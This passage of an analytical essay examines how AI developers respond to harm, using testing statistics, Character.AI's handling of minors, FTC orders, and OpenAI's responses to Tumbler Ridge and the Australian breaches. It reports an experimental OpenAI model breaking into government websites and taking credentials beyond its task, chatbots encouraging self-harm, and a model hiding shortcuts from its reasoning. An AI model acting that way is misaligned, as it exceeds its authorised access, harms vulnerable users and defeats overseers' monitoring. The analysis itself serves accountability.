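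| Retraining | Replace the model, or weaken the new behaviour by accident in the next update | The same, if the company says which version is running |
| Withdrawal of a feature | Relaunch it, perhaps under another name | Whether the feature is there |
| Deletion of a model or its data | Build it again, at great cost | Little, unless an auditor has access |
| Binding order from a court or regulator | Persuade the court or regulator to change it, or break it and risk a penalty | Usually the full text, and who enforces it |

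A change that is hard to undo can be the wrong one. For example, an order that requires a particular filter could force a company to keep it after better methods appear. A filter is often the right choice at first because engineers can install it quickly, but users may get around it just as quickly, as they did with Grok's image limits.

A developer can start with a filter, then make the improvement harder to reverse by retraining the model and signing a contract with customers or victims' representatives. The contract would bar the developer from loosening the safeguard or relaunching the feature until an independent tester confirms that the failure rate has fallen to an agreed level. It should specify the required result but not the method, and it should require the same test for each new version, since an update meant to improve something else can bring the old failure back.

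### How many conversations to test

Suppose a chatbot has encouraged some users to harm themselves, and its developer says that the corrected version does so in fewer than 1 in 200,000 conversations. A tester runs many conversations and finds no failures. Whether this supports the claim depends on how often the same test would also find no failures in a model with a higher failure rate than the developer claims.

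If the true failure rate is exactly 1 in 200,000, the chance that *n* independent conversations contain no failure is (1 − 1/200,000)ⁿ. For 200,000 conversations this is about 37%, so even a model that had missed the target could easily produce no failures. The chance falls to 5% at about 599,000 conversations, so a test of 600,000 with no failures gives 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 200,000.

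Statisticians use a shortcut called the *rule of three*. If *n* trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983), because small medical trials often report no serious side effects.

| Clean trials | Failure rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 17 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
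| 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 |
| 200,000 | 1 in 67,000 |
| 600,000 | 1 in 200,000 |

The 300 drills in the Kenwood plan could show that fewer than 1 in 100 cancellations fail, which is useful but doesn't guarantee that none will.

Even a model that failed in only 1 in 400,000 conversations, half the allowed rate, would have a 78% chance of failing this test by making at least one error in 600,000. With one failure, the tester would need about 950,000 conversations in total to support the same claim, and with two, about 1.26 million. The developer and tester should agree beforehand how many conversations to run and how to treat failures. Otherwise the developer could repeat the test until it got a clean result and publish only that one.

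#### Realistic and independent conversations

The calculation assumes that the conversations are independent and resemble real use. If a tester writes 100 scenarios and runs each of them 6,000 times, the result can be precise for those scenarios but provides little evidence about others. A test of single messages also can't reproduce the months of conversation that preceded some of the worst reported harm. Developers can use another language model to play the users, but it may not write like a distressed 14-year-old.

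The tester should run the same test on the faulty version. If that version failed once in 20,000 real conversations, it should fail about 30 times in 600,000 test conversations. If it passes, the test is missing the problem, and a clean result for the new version doesn't show that the correction works. This is another reason to keep a copy of the system that caused the harm.

Someone also has to judge the answers. If an automatic grader misses one failure in five, the tester needs 750,000 clean conversations instead of 600,000. If the grader also wrongly flags 1 harmless conversation in 1,000, people will have to read several hundred transcripts to check whether any of the flagged failures are real.

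Developers can run far fewer tests if they focus on the conversations where failures are likely. Suppose 1 conversation in 100 is about suicide or self-harm, and all the failures happen there. The target then becomes 1 failure in 2,000 of those conversations, which needs only 6,000 tests without a failure. But this works only if the developer knows where the failures are. Tests in which users mention suicide directly would miss failures that happen when a user only hints at it.

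#### Why a few hostile prompts are not enough

Developers often check a fix by *red teaming*, in which people deliberately try to provoke the harmful behaviour. One harmful answer is enough to show that the fix has failed, but red teaming is a poor way to show that failures are rare. If fifty prompts produce no harmful answers, the failure rate could still be 1 in 17, and prompts written by experts are not a sample of what ordinary users write.

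Journalists' tests can also miss rare failures. *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) describes a reporter's unsuccessful attempts to reproduce behaviour alleged in a lawsuit by Kentucky's attorney general. If the chatbot still failed once in 100 conversations, ten attempts would find no failures about 90% of the time.

A low failure rate can also mean many injuries. A service with 10 million conversations a day that just met the 1 in 200,000 target would fail 50 times a day. The developer should therefore set the target by working out how many people would be hurt at that rate, and keep counting failures in real use after releasing the corrected version.

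Some measured improvements are not real. For example, if a developer penalises a model for discussing shortcuts in its written reasoning, the model may keep taking them but stop mentioning them.

### What makes organisations learn

A company can fix one fault without learning how to prevent the next. Haunschild and Rhee (2004), in *The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning*, studied this using several decades of US car recalls, some voluntary and some mandated by the regulator. They measured learning by whether a carmaker had fewer mandated recalls later, and found that voluntary recalls led to more learning than mandated ones. They put the difference partly down to shallower learning after a mandated recall, when a company may do only what the regulator requires.

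That result isn't conclusive, because carmakers that recall cars voluntarily may have been better run to begin with. A company that volunteers more recalls also leaves fewer for the regulator to force, so its record could improve without its cars becoming safer. And every voluntary recall in the study happened under a regulator that could have ordered one. The study gives companies a good reason to investigate before they are forced to, but it doesn't justify abolishing regulators' power to force them.

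*Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) compared how organisations that launch rockets into orbit learn from failure and from success. Failed launches improved later performance more than successful ones did, and the organisations forgot what they had learned from failures more slowly than what they had learned from successes. The size of a failure affected how much they learned from it.

AI developers have a harder time learning this way. A rocket explosion is public and the organisation that built the rocket bears the loss, but a wrongly refused benefit claim goes unnoticed unless someone complains, and the loss falls on the claimant. A developer that pays one family confidentially and does nothing more loses the information that Madsen and Desai found most valuable. It can keep this information by recording every confirmed failure in one place, including the settled ones, and having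 engineers read the records before each release.

Neither study deals with dishonesty, but *Organizational Reintegration and Trust Repair after an Integrity Violation* (Gillespie, Dietz and Lockey, 2014) does. It is a case study of a British utility company that tried to recover from a scandal over fraud and manipulated data. It examines the value of an open investigation, an accurate explanation, an apology, penance and reform of the organisation's systems as parts of a single effort. A study of one company can't show how much each part contributed, and regained trust doesn't prove that conduct improved. But the case is consistent with the experiments on apologies, in which words did little for a company accused of dishonesty. A vendor that hid its false-alarm rate should change who can see the figures and who can block a sale, because a more accurate detector would not stop it from hiding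 the next problem.

### Character.AI and its younger users

Character.AI lets people create chatbots with a name and a personality, and talk to other users' chatbots. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded the company in 2021. It allowed users as young as 13. In October 2024 Megan Garcia, who lives in Florida, sued the company, its founders and Google. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide earlier that year after months of intimate conversations with the chatbots.

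On the day of the lawsuit, the company introduced changes meant to stop minors from having sexual conversations with chatbots, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. But Harrison Dupré (2026) recalls in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* that Futurism journalists soon found many chatbots on the platform devoted to suicide, including one that discouraged a reporter from contacting a crisis line. These first changes addressed part of one lawsuit but left a closely related danger in place.

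More lawsuits followed, including one in which two Texas families alleged that chatbots had psychologically abused children aged 11 and 17, and that one had called killing parents a "reasonable response" to limits on screen time. In October 2025 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported on a chatbot modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, which kept flirting with a reporter after she said she was a child. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots*, also reported that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, was questioning seven companies, including Character.AI, about their chatbots' effects on children.

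On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chats by 25 November. Until then it would limit their chats to two hours a day at first, then less. It also promised a system for checking users' ages. The ban would affect about 10% of its 20 million users, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reported that in January 2026 Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and settled four others. AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026) lists cases in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas. According to JURIST, the court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case. The filings did not include the terms, so outsiders can't tell whether Character.AI promised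 the families any change to its product.

#### Pressure or initiative

| When | Pressure | What Character.AI did |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia's lawsuit | Limited sexual conversations with minors |
| December 2024 | The Texas families' lawsuit | Announced a separate model for teenagers, and parental controls |
| September to October 2025 | The FTC's inquiry, more lawsuits and press investigations | Announced the end of open-ended chat for under-18s |
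| October to December 2026 | State attorneys general objected to the sale of children's data | Left accounts of under-18s out of the sale |

On the public record, pressure came before each change. The company said, in a statement that SiliconANGLE quoted, that it had seen news reports and received regulators' questions about teenagers' chats. But it also showed some initiative. No law or court order required the ban, which the company called more conservative than its peers' policies. Work on the October 2024 changes probably began before the lawsuit, since engineers are unlikely to have built them in a day, although the company may have known the suit was coming.

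Haunschild and Rhee's recall study would lead us to expect shallow learning from corrections made under pressure, and the first year at Character.AI seems to fit. The company corrected the problems raised in the latest lawsuit or news story. The ban in November 2025 was broader, but Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the plaintiffs, told Nolan that it left in place the features that make users emotionally dependent, for both adults and children.

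#### Whether the corrections worked

Most of the evidence on the earlier measures is unfavorable. Kentucky's lawsuit alleges that in 2025, after the first two rounds of changes, chatbots encouraged users, including children, to starve or injure themselves. The conversations it describes appear to have been selected for their severity, so if accurate, they show that failures continued but not how common they were.

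One reason, which the Epstein chatbot suggests, is that a safeguard based on a user's registered age does nothing when the user gives a different age in conversation. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of companion chatbots, one teenager describes a chatbot that kept using sexual language after they said they were underage.

The November 2025 ban did take effect, according to Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, but its results are much less clear. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people's use of Character.AI, reports that it is easy to sign up with a false age and that, anecdotally, young people still get access. That is weak evidence, but the company has not offered better. A year after the announcement, Character.AI still held more than 2.1 million US accounts registered to minors, out of more than 21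 million, according to figures from the states reported in Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (2026). Many of those accounts may be dormant, and the figure leaves out teenagers who claimed to be adults.

Outside testers could have settled much of this. Three hundred of them could have signed up with false ages, described themselves as 14 in conversation, and recorded whether the platform stopped them. If the platform stopped all 300, it would probably be missing fewer than 1 such user in 100. As late as 2026, *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats*, an audit of popular chatbots, was the first study its researchers knew of that tested whether chatbots act on a user's age in practice.

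No one knows whether the ban reduced self-harm either, and it could have done some damage. In KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*, a UC Berkeley bioethics professor warns that the cut-off might put some young users at risk of self-harm. Some teenagers in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* supported protection but thought that abrupt, total restrictions also took away comfort and creative outlets. Character.AI was right to reduce access gradually. It should also have followed up with its heaviest users, since it knew who they were and how long they spent in chats.

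#### A ban the next owner could lift

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Lawsuits and the ban were not the only causes. According to the chief executive's declaration, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its total revenue never passed $5.3 million a month. Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the company's own filings describe the business as unsustainable even without the legal costs.

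Character.AI's bankruptcy showed how weak a voluntary correction can be. Forty attorneys general told the court that the company's limits on minors were voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). At their urging, the court ordered the appointment of a privacy ombudsman to review the sale.

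*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), dated 2 December, names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the winning bidder for the platform, at more than $32 million. The buyer will not receive under-18s' accounts or the associated data. The company said that the buyer is committed to its safety standards, but it did not describe any duty to keep the ban. The court will consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

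Leaving the accounts out of the sale may not remove what the models learned from them. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, argues that the court should pause the sale until it knows how the company built the models, because they may derive from data the company had no right to use. This is a sensible demand if the company's records can quickly show how it built the models. A long delay could leave the company without enough money to run its safeguards or pay anyone with a claim against it.

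### What happened under Federal Trade Commission orders

A binding order solves the problem of reversal on paper. The FTC's orders against Facebook show how much also depends on who checks compliance.

In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of telling users that they could keep information private and then repeatedly letting others see it. The final order, in August 2012, barred Facebook from misrepresenting its privacy practices and required it to get users' consent before overriding their settings. Facebook also had to run a privacy programme and pay for an independent assessment every two years for 20 years.

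The FTC later alleged that Facebook began breaking the order within months. In December 2012, for example, it removed a warning from its main privacy page that apps used by someone's friends could collect that person's information. The consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on up to 87 million people through this kind of access. Facebook learned of it in 2015, but most of those people did not find out until 2018. An assessment by the accounting firm PwC that covered the two years from February 2015 nevertheless found Facebook's privacy controls effective. The order made someone responsible for the work, set dates and required an outside check, but the assessor relied too heavily on what the company's managers said.

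The FTC's 2019 settlement with Facebook tried to repair that weakness and added a $5 billion penalty, less than a quarter of the company's 2018 profit. The assessor must now gather and test its own evidence rather than rely mainly on managers' assertions, and the FTC can approve or remove the assessor. Facebook also had to create an independent privacy committee on its board, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had to certify compliance personally, with penalties for a false certificate. Two of the FTC's five commissioners voted against the settlement, partly because it did not change Facebook's business model.

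The stronger check found more problems. In 2023 the FTC said that the assessor had identified gaps in the company's privacy programme. It also accused the company, by then called Meta, of misleading parents about who could contact their children on Messenger Kids, and proposed to bar it from profiting from minors' data. Meta contested this in court. In August 2026, to settle separate complaints by state attorneys general over alleged harm to minors, Meta agreed to make numerous changes to Facebook and Instagram and potentially pay about $18 billion, according to *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026), a report by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

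Facebook's record is therefore only limited evidence that enforcement works. The first order did not prevent a huge breach of its terms, and the company paid for it seven years after signing. But the order made that penalty possible, because the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first act of deception. A company that has only made a public promise doesn't face the same penalty for breaking it.

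The FTC's case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid is closer to the harm at Kenwood. From 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, and that these were more likely in stores in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. Staff followed, searched or publicly accused people who had done nothing. In one store, they stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

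The Federal Trade Commission's order against Rite Aid, announced in December 2023, banned the company from using facial recognition for security for five years. It also made Rite Aid delete the images it had collected and the algorithms built from them. If Rite Aid later used any biometric system, it would have to test it and tell people when it added them to the system or took action against them.

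Rite Aid had already stopped using the system in 2020, around the time Reuters published an investigation of it, so the order mostly kept the company from using it again. The company was in bankruptcy when it settled and went bankrupt again in 2025. It closed its last stores that October, less than two years into the ban, so nobody could observe the ban's full effect. The order also provided no compensation for the people staff had wrongly stopped.

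FTC orders of this kind normally also bind a company's successors. The court handling Character.AI's sale could similarly require the buyer, as a condition of the purchase, to keep the ban on open-ended chat for minors, have an outside party test the age checks, and publish the result.

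## Judging a response: OpenAI after Tumbler Ridge and after the Australian intrusions

Companies describe almost every response to an incident as taking responsibility, so outsiders need a way to check whether they have. OpenAI had to respond to two incidents in 2026. One was a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, by someone whose ChatGPT account the company had banned without telling the police. In the other, OpenAI's own models got into Australian government websites without permission.

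### Five tests

Five tests help to separate real correction from reputation management. Most of the evidence they need is public.

1. **Cost.** Did the response cost the developer something? Payments, withdrawn products and embarrassing admissions all count. Credits for the developer's own services count for less, because they are cheap to provide and may win customers.
2. **Specificity.** Is the promise specific enough to be broken? A developer can break a promise to tell victims within three days. It can't break a promise to "work closely with stakeholders".
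3. **Participation.** Did the people harmed shape the response? The best evidence is something the developer changed because they asked for it.
4. **Verification.** Can outsiders check that the developer did what it promised, and that it worked?
5. **Timing.** Did the developer act before or after a lawsuit, a news report or a demand from a regulator?

Verification is the most important test, because without it people have to take the developer's word for the rest. If a response is both vague and impossible to check, outsiders can't distinguish it from reputation management, even if the motive was good. Timing matters less, since late payments still help the people who receive them. It is mostly evidence of motive, and a developer that acts only under pressure will probably ignore harm that nobody reports.

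None of the five tests measures whether the people harmed are better off. A developer could pass them all with a costly, well-audited safety programme and still pay the victims nothing. Anyone judging a response therefore also has to ask whether the developer stopped the harm, told people, investigated, apologised, paid compensation, offered to meet the victims and corrected the system.

### Tumbler Ridge

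OpenAI banned the account in June 2025. The Wall Street Journal later reported that staff had seen conversations about gun violence and that some had wanted to tell the police. OpenAI decided that the conversations did not show a credible and imminent risk of serious harm, which was its threshold for a report.

On 10 February 2026 the 18-year-old user killed two relatives at home, then five students and an educational assistant at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School. According to *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026), the user had gotten around the ban by opening a second account. OpenAI contacted the police after the shooting.

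In late February, after the newspaper's report and a summons from Canada's AI minister, OpenAI changed its rules for alerting police. A user would no longer have to reveal a target, a method and a time before the company could report them. OpenAI also promised a direct line to Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. It said it would have reported the account under the new rules.

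That was a significant admission, because OpenAI had been free to adopt the same rules a year earlier. It is much less clear whether a report would have prevented the shooting. Police had already visited the home several times over mental health concerns. A report from OpenAI might have changed how they assessed the danger, or just led to one more visit.

In March, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the premier of British Columbia, David Eby, and the mayor of Tumbler Ridge, Darryl Krakowka, that he would apologise to the town. On 23 April, Krakowka said he did not know when the apology would come. The local news site Tumbler RidgeLines published Altman's letter the next day, 73 days after the shooting.

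Families of the victims filed seven lawsuits in a federal court in California, alleging that OpenAI was negligent in not telling the police. At the start of September, 30 students and staff from the school also sued, bringing the total to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. OpenAI contests the claims, and no court has tested them.

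Eby blamed OpenAI for the new lawsuits, saying it had walked away from mediation. CP24's *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, says it walked away* (2026) reports that he called this "inexcusable and disgraceful" and said the province intended to join the litigation. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company would "continue to engage in good faith". Neither side has publicly explained what the mediation covered or why it failed, so Eby's account is incomplete evidence of bad faith.

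On 18 September OpenAI asked the California court to dismiss the cases, arguing that they belonged in British Columbia. Weichel reports that OpenAI said the shooting raises questions about local policing, mental health care, gun rules and schools, and that the witnesses and records are there. This is a reasonable argument about the shooting itself. But the families' main question is why OpenAI didn't make a report, and the people who made that decision worked for a company based in California.

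Moving the cases to Canada would also probably reduce what OpenAI might have to pay, because Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering and British Columbia's law offers bereaved relatives very little for grief. A company is entitled to defend itself, but this defence makes it harder to read the April letter as a commitment to put things right.

### Altman's letter, sentence by sentence

The first nine of the letter's thirteen sentences are mainly condolences. In the first two, Altman calls the town's pain unimaginable and says he has often thought about its people. He may well have meant this, but nobody can check whether he did.

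In the third sentence, he says the mayor and premier told him about the anger and sadness in the town. He doesn't mention talking to any bereaved family. In the fourth, he says that he and the two officials agreed that a public apology was necessary but that the town needed time. This explains why the apology came late. He offers no other explanation in the letter, including for why OpenAI didn't call the police.

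Waiting may have been kind to some families. But Altman recognises in the fifth sentence that people grieve in their own way and at their own pace. That is a good reason to ask each family what it wanted instead of settling the date with two politicians. Respecting people's grief is also no reason to withhold facts from a family that wants them.

The sixth to ninth sentences offer condolences, say that nobody should have to suffer such a tragedy, call the loss of a child the worst thing imaginable, and express sympathy for the victims, their families, the town and the province. Someone with no connection to the shooting could have written them. The sentence about losing a child leaves out the family of the educational assistant.

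Altman apologizes in the tenth sentence, saying he is deeply sorry that OpenAI did not alert the police to the account it had banned. This is the best sentence in the letter. He identifies something the company failed to do, without an "if" or a "may", and doesn't blame the police or anyone else. But he doesn't mention the second account, or say who made the decision, what they had read or whether colleagues disagreed. He also regrets the failure without saying the decision was wrong, a distinction that matters to a court and to the families.

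In the eleventh sentence, he concedes that words can never be enough and says an apology is needed to recognise the harm and loss, but he then offers nothing besides words. In the twelfth, he repeats his promise to the mayor and premier to find ways to prevent similar tragedies. OpenAI could hardly break this promise, because it could always say it was still looking. In the last sentence, he says the company will keep working with governments to help ensure that nothing like this happens again. By saying "help", he makes OpenAI responsible for an unspecified share of a result that no company could guarantee.

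The letter contains three of the six components of an apology: a lot of regret, a partial acknowledgement of responsibility and a weak promise to change. It doesn't explain the failure or offer repair. Altman was right to leave out the sixth component, a request for forgiveness.

The strangest omission from Altman's letter is the new rules for alerting police, which OpenAI had announced two months earlier. They were the one change a family could have held the company to. Altman could have described the rules, said that they would have covered this account, and promised to publish how often the company used them. That would have improved the letter far more than warmer language. The company's lawyers probably worried about making admissions, but OpenAI had already told the Canadian government most of this.

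### The harm of reporting more people

Reporting users to the police can also hurt people who were never going to attack anyone. Police could visit a novelist planning a murder scene, a teenager who made a bad joke or someone who described violent intrusive thoughts. An armed visit can be dangerous for a person in a mental health crisis. People may also stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, and it could then no longer direct them to help.

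The difficulty is that attackers are extremely rare. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot and 20 of them will commit a serious attack within a year.

| Rule | People reported | Future attackers among them | People reported who would have hurt nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 500 | 5 | 495 |
| Loose | 10,000 | 12 | 9,988 |

These figures are invented, but any rule for predicting rare events will produce a similar pattern. The looser rule identifies seven more attackers and reports 9,493 more harmless people, or about 1,360 for each extra attacker. Whether this is worthwhile depends largely on what police do with a report. If a trained officer makes a phone call and checks whether the person owns a gun, many people would accept the trade. If armed officers break down the door, the looser rule could injure more people than it saves.

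The objection is a good argument against reporting everyone who mentions violence, but it doesn't justify OpenAI's decision in June 2025, because staff had already reviewed that account and thought it dangerous enough to ban. A company could also take steps short of a police report, such as having a clinician review the conversations, offering the user a crisis counsellor, or contacting a parent if the user is a child. A ban alone removes the company's own risk, but the person may be just as dangerous as before.

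A developer should not decide by itself how many wrongful reports are acceptable. The bereaved families know firsthand what can happen when a developer does not report a user, and they should help set the rules. So should people likely to be reported by mistake, including people with mental illness, young users and communities with bad experiences of the police, which in British Columbia would include Indigenous people. Privacy regulators can judge which data a report should contain, and police can say which reports they could follow up.

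Legislators should set the threshold for reporting users to the police, because voters can remove them but not a company's safety staff. An independent reviewer could examine a sample of the accounts the company reported and of those it banned without reporting. The company should publish, for each country, how many people it reported and what followed. It also needs different rules for countries where the police persecute critics of the government, because a report there could put an innocent person in prison.

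### The Australian intrusions

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not plan to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. Gibson (2026) explains in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* that one task was to find the government's spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. OpenAI meant the model to use published statistics. When the model couldn't find them, it broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website run by the federal agency Services Australia, and kept looking there.

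The break-in happened early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI found it only after its agents hacked Hugging Face in July, which prompted a review of earlier training runs. Its security team had recorded the Medicare case by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and texts the government released to parliament. The table counts the days from 12 August until OpenAI told each agency, using dates from Stanciuc's *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (2026).

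| Agency | What OpenAI's models did | Told | Days after 12 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services Australia | Ran commands on the server, took internal files, credentials and statistics, and left files behind | 10 September | 29 |
| Victorian Department of Health | Used an exposed access key to download survey totals and settings | 10 September | 29 |
| NSW Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research | Used credentials from a public crime map to get settings and logs | 18 September | 37 |
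| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Tried and failed to get past access controls, and downloaded data that appears to have been public | 24 September | 43 |

OpenAI says its models took no individual medical or crime records. It was slowest to tell the Institute of Health and Welfare because it thought that case did not meet its criteria for disclosure. According to *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026), the company gave as its reason that the activity "seemed consistent with public access". That description fits the downloads but not the failed attempts to bypass the controls. An agency would want to know about an attempted break-in even if it failed.

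#### A poor first notice

OpenAI emailed Services Australia at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, using an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff found the message about 36 hours later, during a routine check of the inbox, and spent the following Monday and Tuesday confirming that the weakness was real. Information Age reports that the prime minister's office and the main cybersecurity officials did not hear about it until nine days after the email. Some of that delay was the government's fault, but a phone call to a senior official would have avoided most of it.

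The content of the email was also a problem, because OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. Less than three weeks later, the company's public statement, which Gibson reproduces, listed credentials among the things the model had taken. OpenAI may have learned more in between, which is normal in an early investigation. But the difference affects what the agency needs to do, because stolen credentials have to be changed immediately. It is not known when OpenAI corrected the mistake with Services Australia.

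Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the Medicare breach on 23 September, before OpenAI had said anything publicly. Five days later the company apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It admitted that its models had accessed the websites without authorisation and that it had handled the response badly. It said it had waited so it could give the government a full account, but that it should have shared its early findings sooner.

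This was a much better apology than the Tumbler Ridge letter. OpenAI described what the model was trying to do, what it took from each agency, and what had gone wrong in the company's own response. It also made several promises that someone could check:

- It would set up a taskforce of local experts from outside the company, who would propose better reporting rules and ways to protect government systems before the end of the year.
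- It would give Australian governments and businesses credits from a $1 billion cyber defence fund.
- It would send Kwon to answer questions in parliament.

OpenAI also said it had cut off live internet access in the research environments involved, so that models there see only stored copies of web pages. According to Smalley and Greig, the company claimed its current monitoring would have detected the Australian activity and urgently alerted staff. Outsiders could test this claim by running the June records through the new monitoring system, but OpenAI has not announced such a test.

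#### The hearing

Kwon appeared before a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October, after Altman declined to attend. He began with an apology and had to answer the committee's questions. Outside, he told reporters that he was sorry but took no questions from them (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*).

He conceded that OpenAI should have told the agencies much sooner, and said it now believed it was "better to inform, even with partial information". OpenAI would immediately notify anyone affected by a future breach and send regular updates. It was also extending its search for other incidents back to November 2025. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that the company had by then informed more than 100 organisations worldwide and was spending over $500,000 a day on the review.

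Kwon also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the break-in without OpenAI's email. OpenAI deserves credit for sending it, because the company could probably have kept quiet. The case also creates a problem for regulators, because other developers may decide not to look for incidents if reporting one brings weeks of bad headlines and staying silent brings none. Dave Orr of Anthropic told the committee that his company had looked for similar cases in Australian government systems and found none, and that it would have reported any within days. Outsiders have no easy way to check either statement.

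Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies currently decide how, when and what to report. A legal duty to report would make silence riskier, and OpenAI and Anthropic both told the committee that they would welcome one.

#### What has happened since

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* called OpenAI's engagement since the first notice "constructive", but found the timing and method of that notice inadequate. It also criticised the government, whose procedures for malicious hacking were not designed for a case like this one. It recommended that officials work with OpenAI's taskforce and consider mandatory reporting with deadlines.

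The Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November, but this did not create a reporting duty or set a start date (EconoTimes, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026). It also plans an AI safety regulator and a requirement for AI companies to report hacks (Stanciuc, *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*, 2026). Information Age expects the legislation in 2027.

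OpenAI has kept its promise to send Kwon, and the government says its cooperation has been good. In early December, the taskforce's membership, what it had produced, and how much Australia had received in credits were unknown. The taskforce's year-end deadline will be an easy test of whether the company keeps to its own dates.

### Both responses against the tests

"Not known" means that there is no public evidence either way.

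| | Tumbler Ridge | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| **Tasks** | | |
| Stop the harm | Banned the account, but the user opened another | Cut live internet access in the research environments after the event |
| Tell those affected | Contacted police after the shooting; when it told families is not known | Told agencies 29 to 43 days after finding the activity |
| Investigate | Findings on its own decision: not known | Published its findings; the government also carried out a review |
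| Apologise | Letter after 73 days, with no explanation of the failure | Detailed statement, then an apology in person |
| Pay | Mediation failed; any payments are not known | Credits promised; amount and any cash payments not known |
| Meet those harmed | Altman spoke to the premier and mayor; meetings with families not known | Kwon answered a committee's questions in public |
| Correct the system | Looser rules for alerting police; results not known | New limits on internet access and more monitoring; no published outside test |
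| **Tests** | | |
| Cost | Little from the letter; the cost of the lawsuits is undecided | Over $500,000 a day for a worldwide review, plus credits |
| Specificity | Letter: no. Police rules: partly | Mostly yes, including a deadline for the taskforce |
| Participation | Officials discussed the apology; families' role not known | Agencies' role not known; outside experts are to advise |
| Verification | Not from public information | Dates and emails: yes. New safeguards: no |
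| Timing | New rules and apology came after press reports and political pressure | Three of the four notices came before Albanese made the Medicare breach public; the last notice and the apology came after |

Australia got the better response, although not in every respect. OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Services Australia what it already knew, which is hard to excuse when the agency still had a security hole that other attackers could use. The new rules for alerting police after Tumbler Ridge may also matter more than anything OpenAI promised Australia, because they could save lives. But nobody outside the company can yet say how often it has used them or what happened to the people it reported.

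The $500,000 a day that OpenAI spends on the review is weaker evidence of good faith than it looks. OpenAI needs to find out what its own models have done, and it would face much worse trouble if another victim found out first. The review has helped the more than 100 organisations OpenAI informed, but almost none of the money goes towards a remedy for the Australian agencies, whose staff had to check and repair their systems.

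### Why a government got fuller answers than bereaved families

OpenAI apologized to Australia five days after the public learned of the company's involvement, and to Tumbler Ridge after about two months. It also explained to Australia what it had done and why it had been slow, but gave the Tumbler Ridge families one sentence about the decision that mattered most to them. OpenAI's response to Australia looks worse when measured from the June break-in, because the Australian government heard nothing for nearly three months.

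*Power* is an obvious reason. Australia's parliament can hold hearings and pass laws, and OpenAI wants to build its business there. Pearlman describes Australia's government as keen to attract investment from American AI companies, which want public approval for data centres and research labs. A family in a remote town has no comparable influence. Richards and her co-authors saw tentative signs in the AI Incident Database that organisations get fuller answers than individual users.

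But being a government can't be the whole explanation, because Eby leads one too. He got an apology for the town, but by his account the company then abandoned mediation. The important difference may be that the Australian government was the victim and, as far as is known, was not asking for damages. Admitting that a model copied some statistics costs OpenAI little, while admitting that staff should have reported a future killer could cost it a great deal in 37 lawsuits. OpenAI still took some legal risk by answering questions in Australia, which was considering whether the hack had broken its laws.

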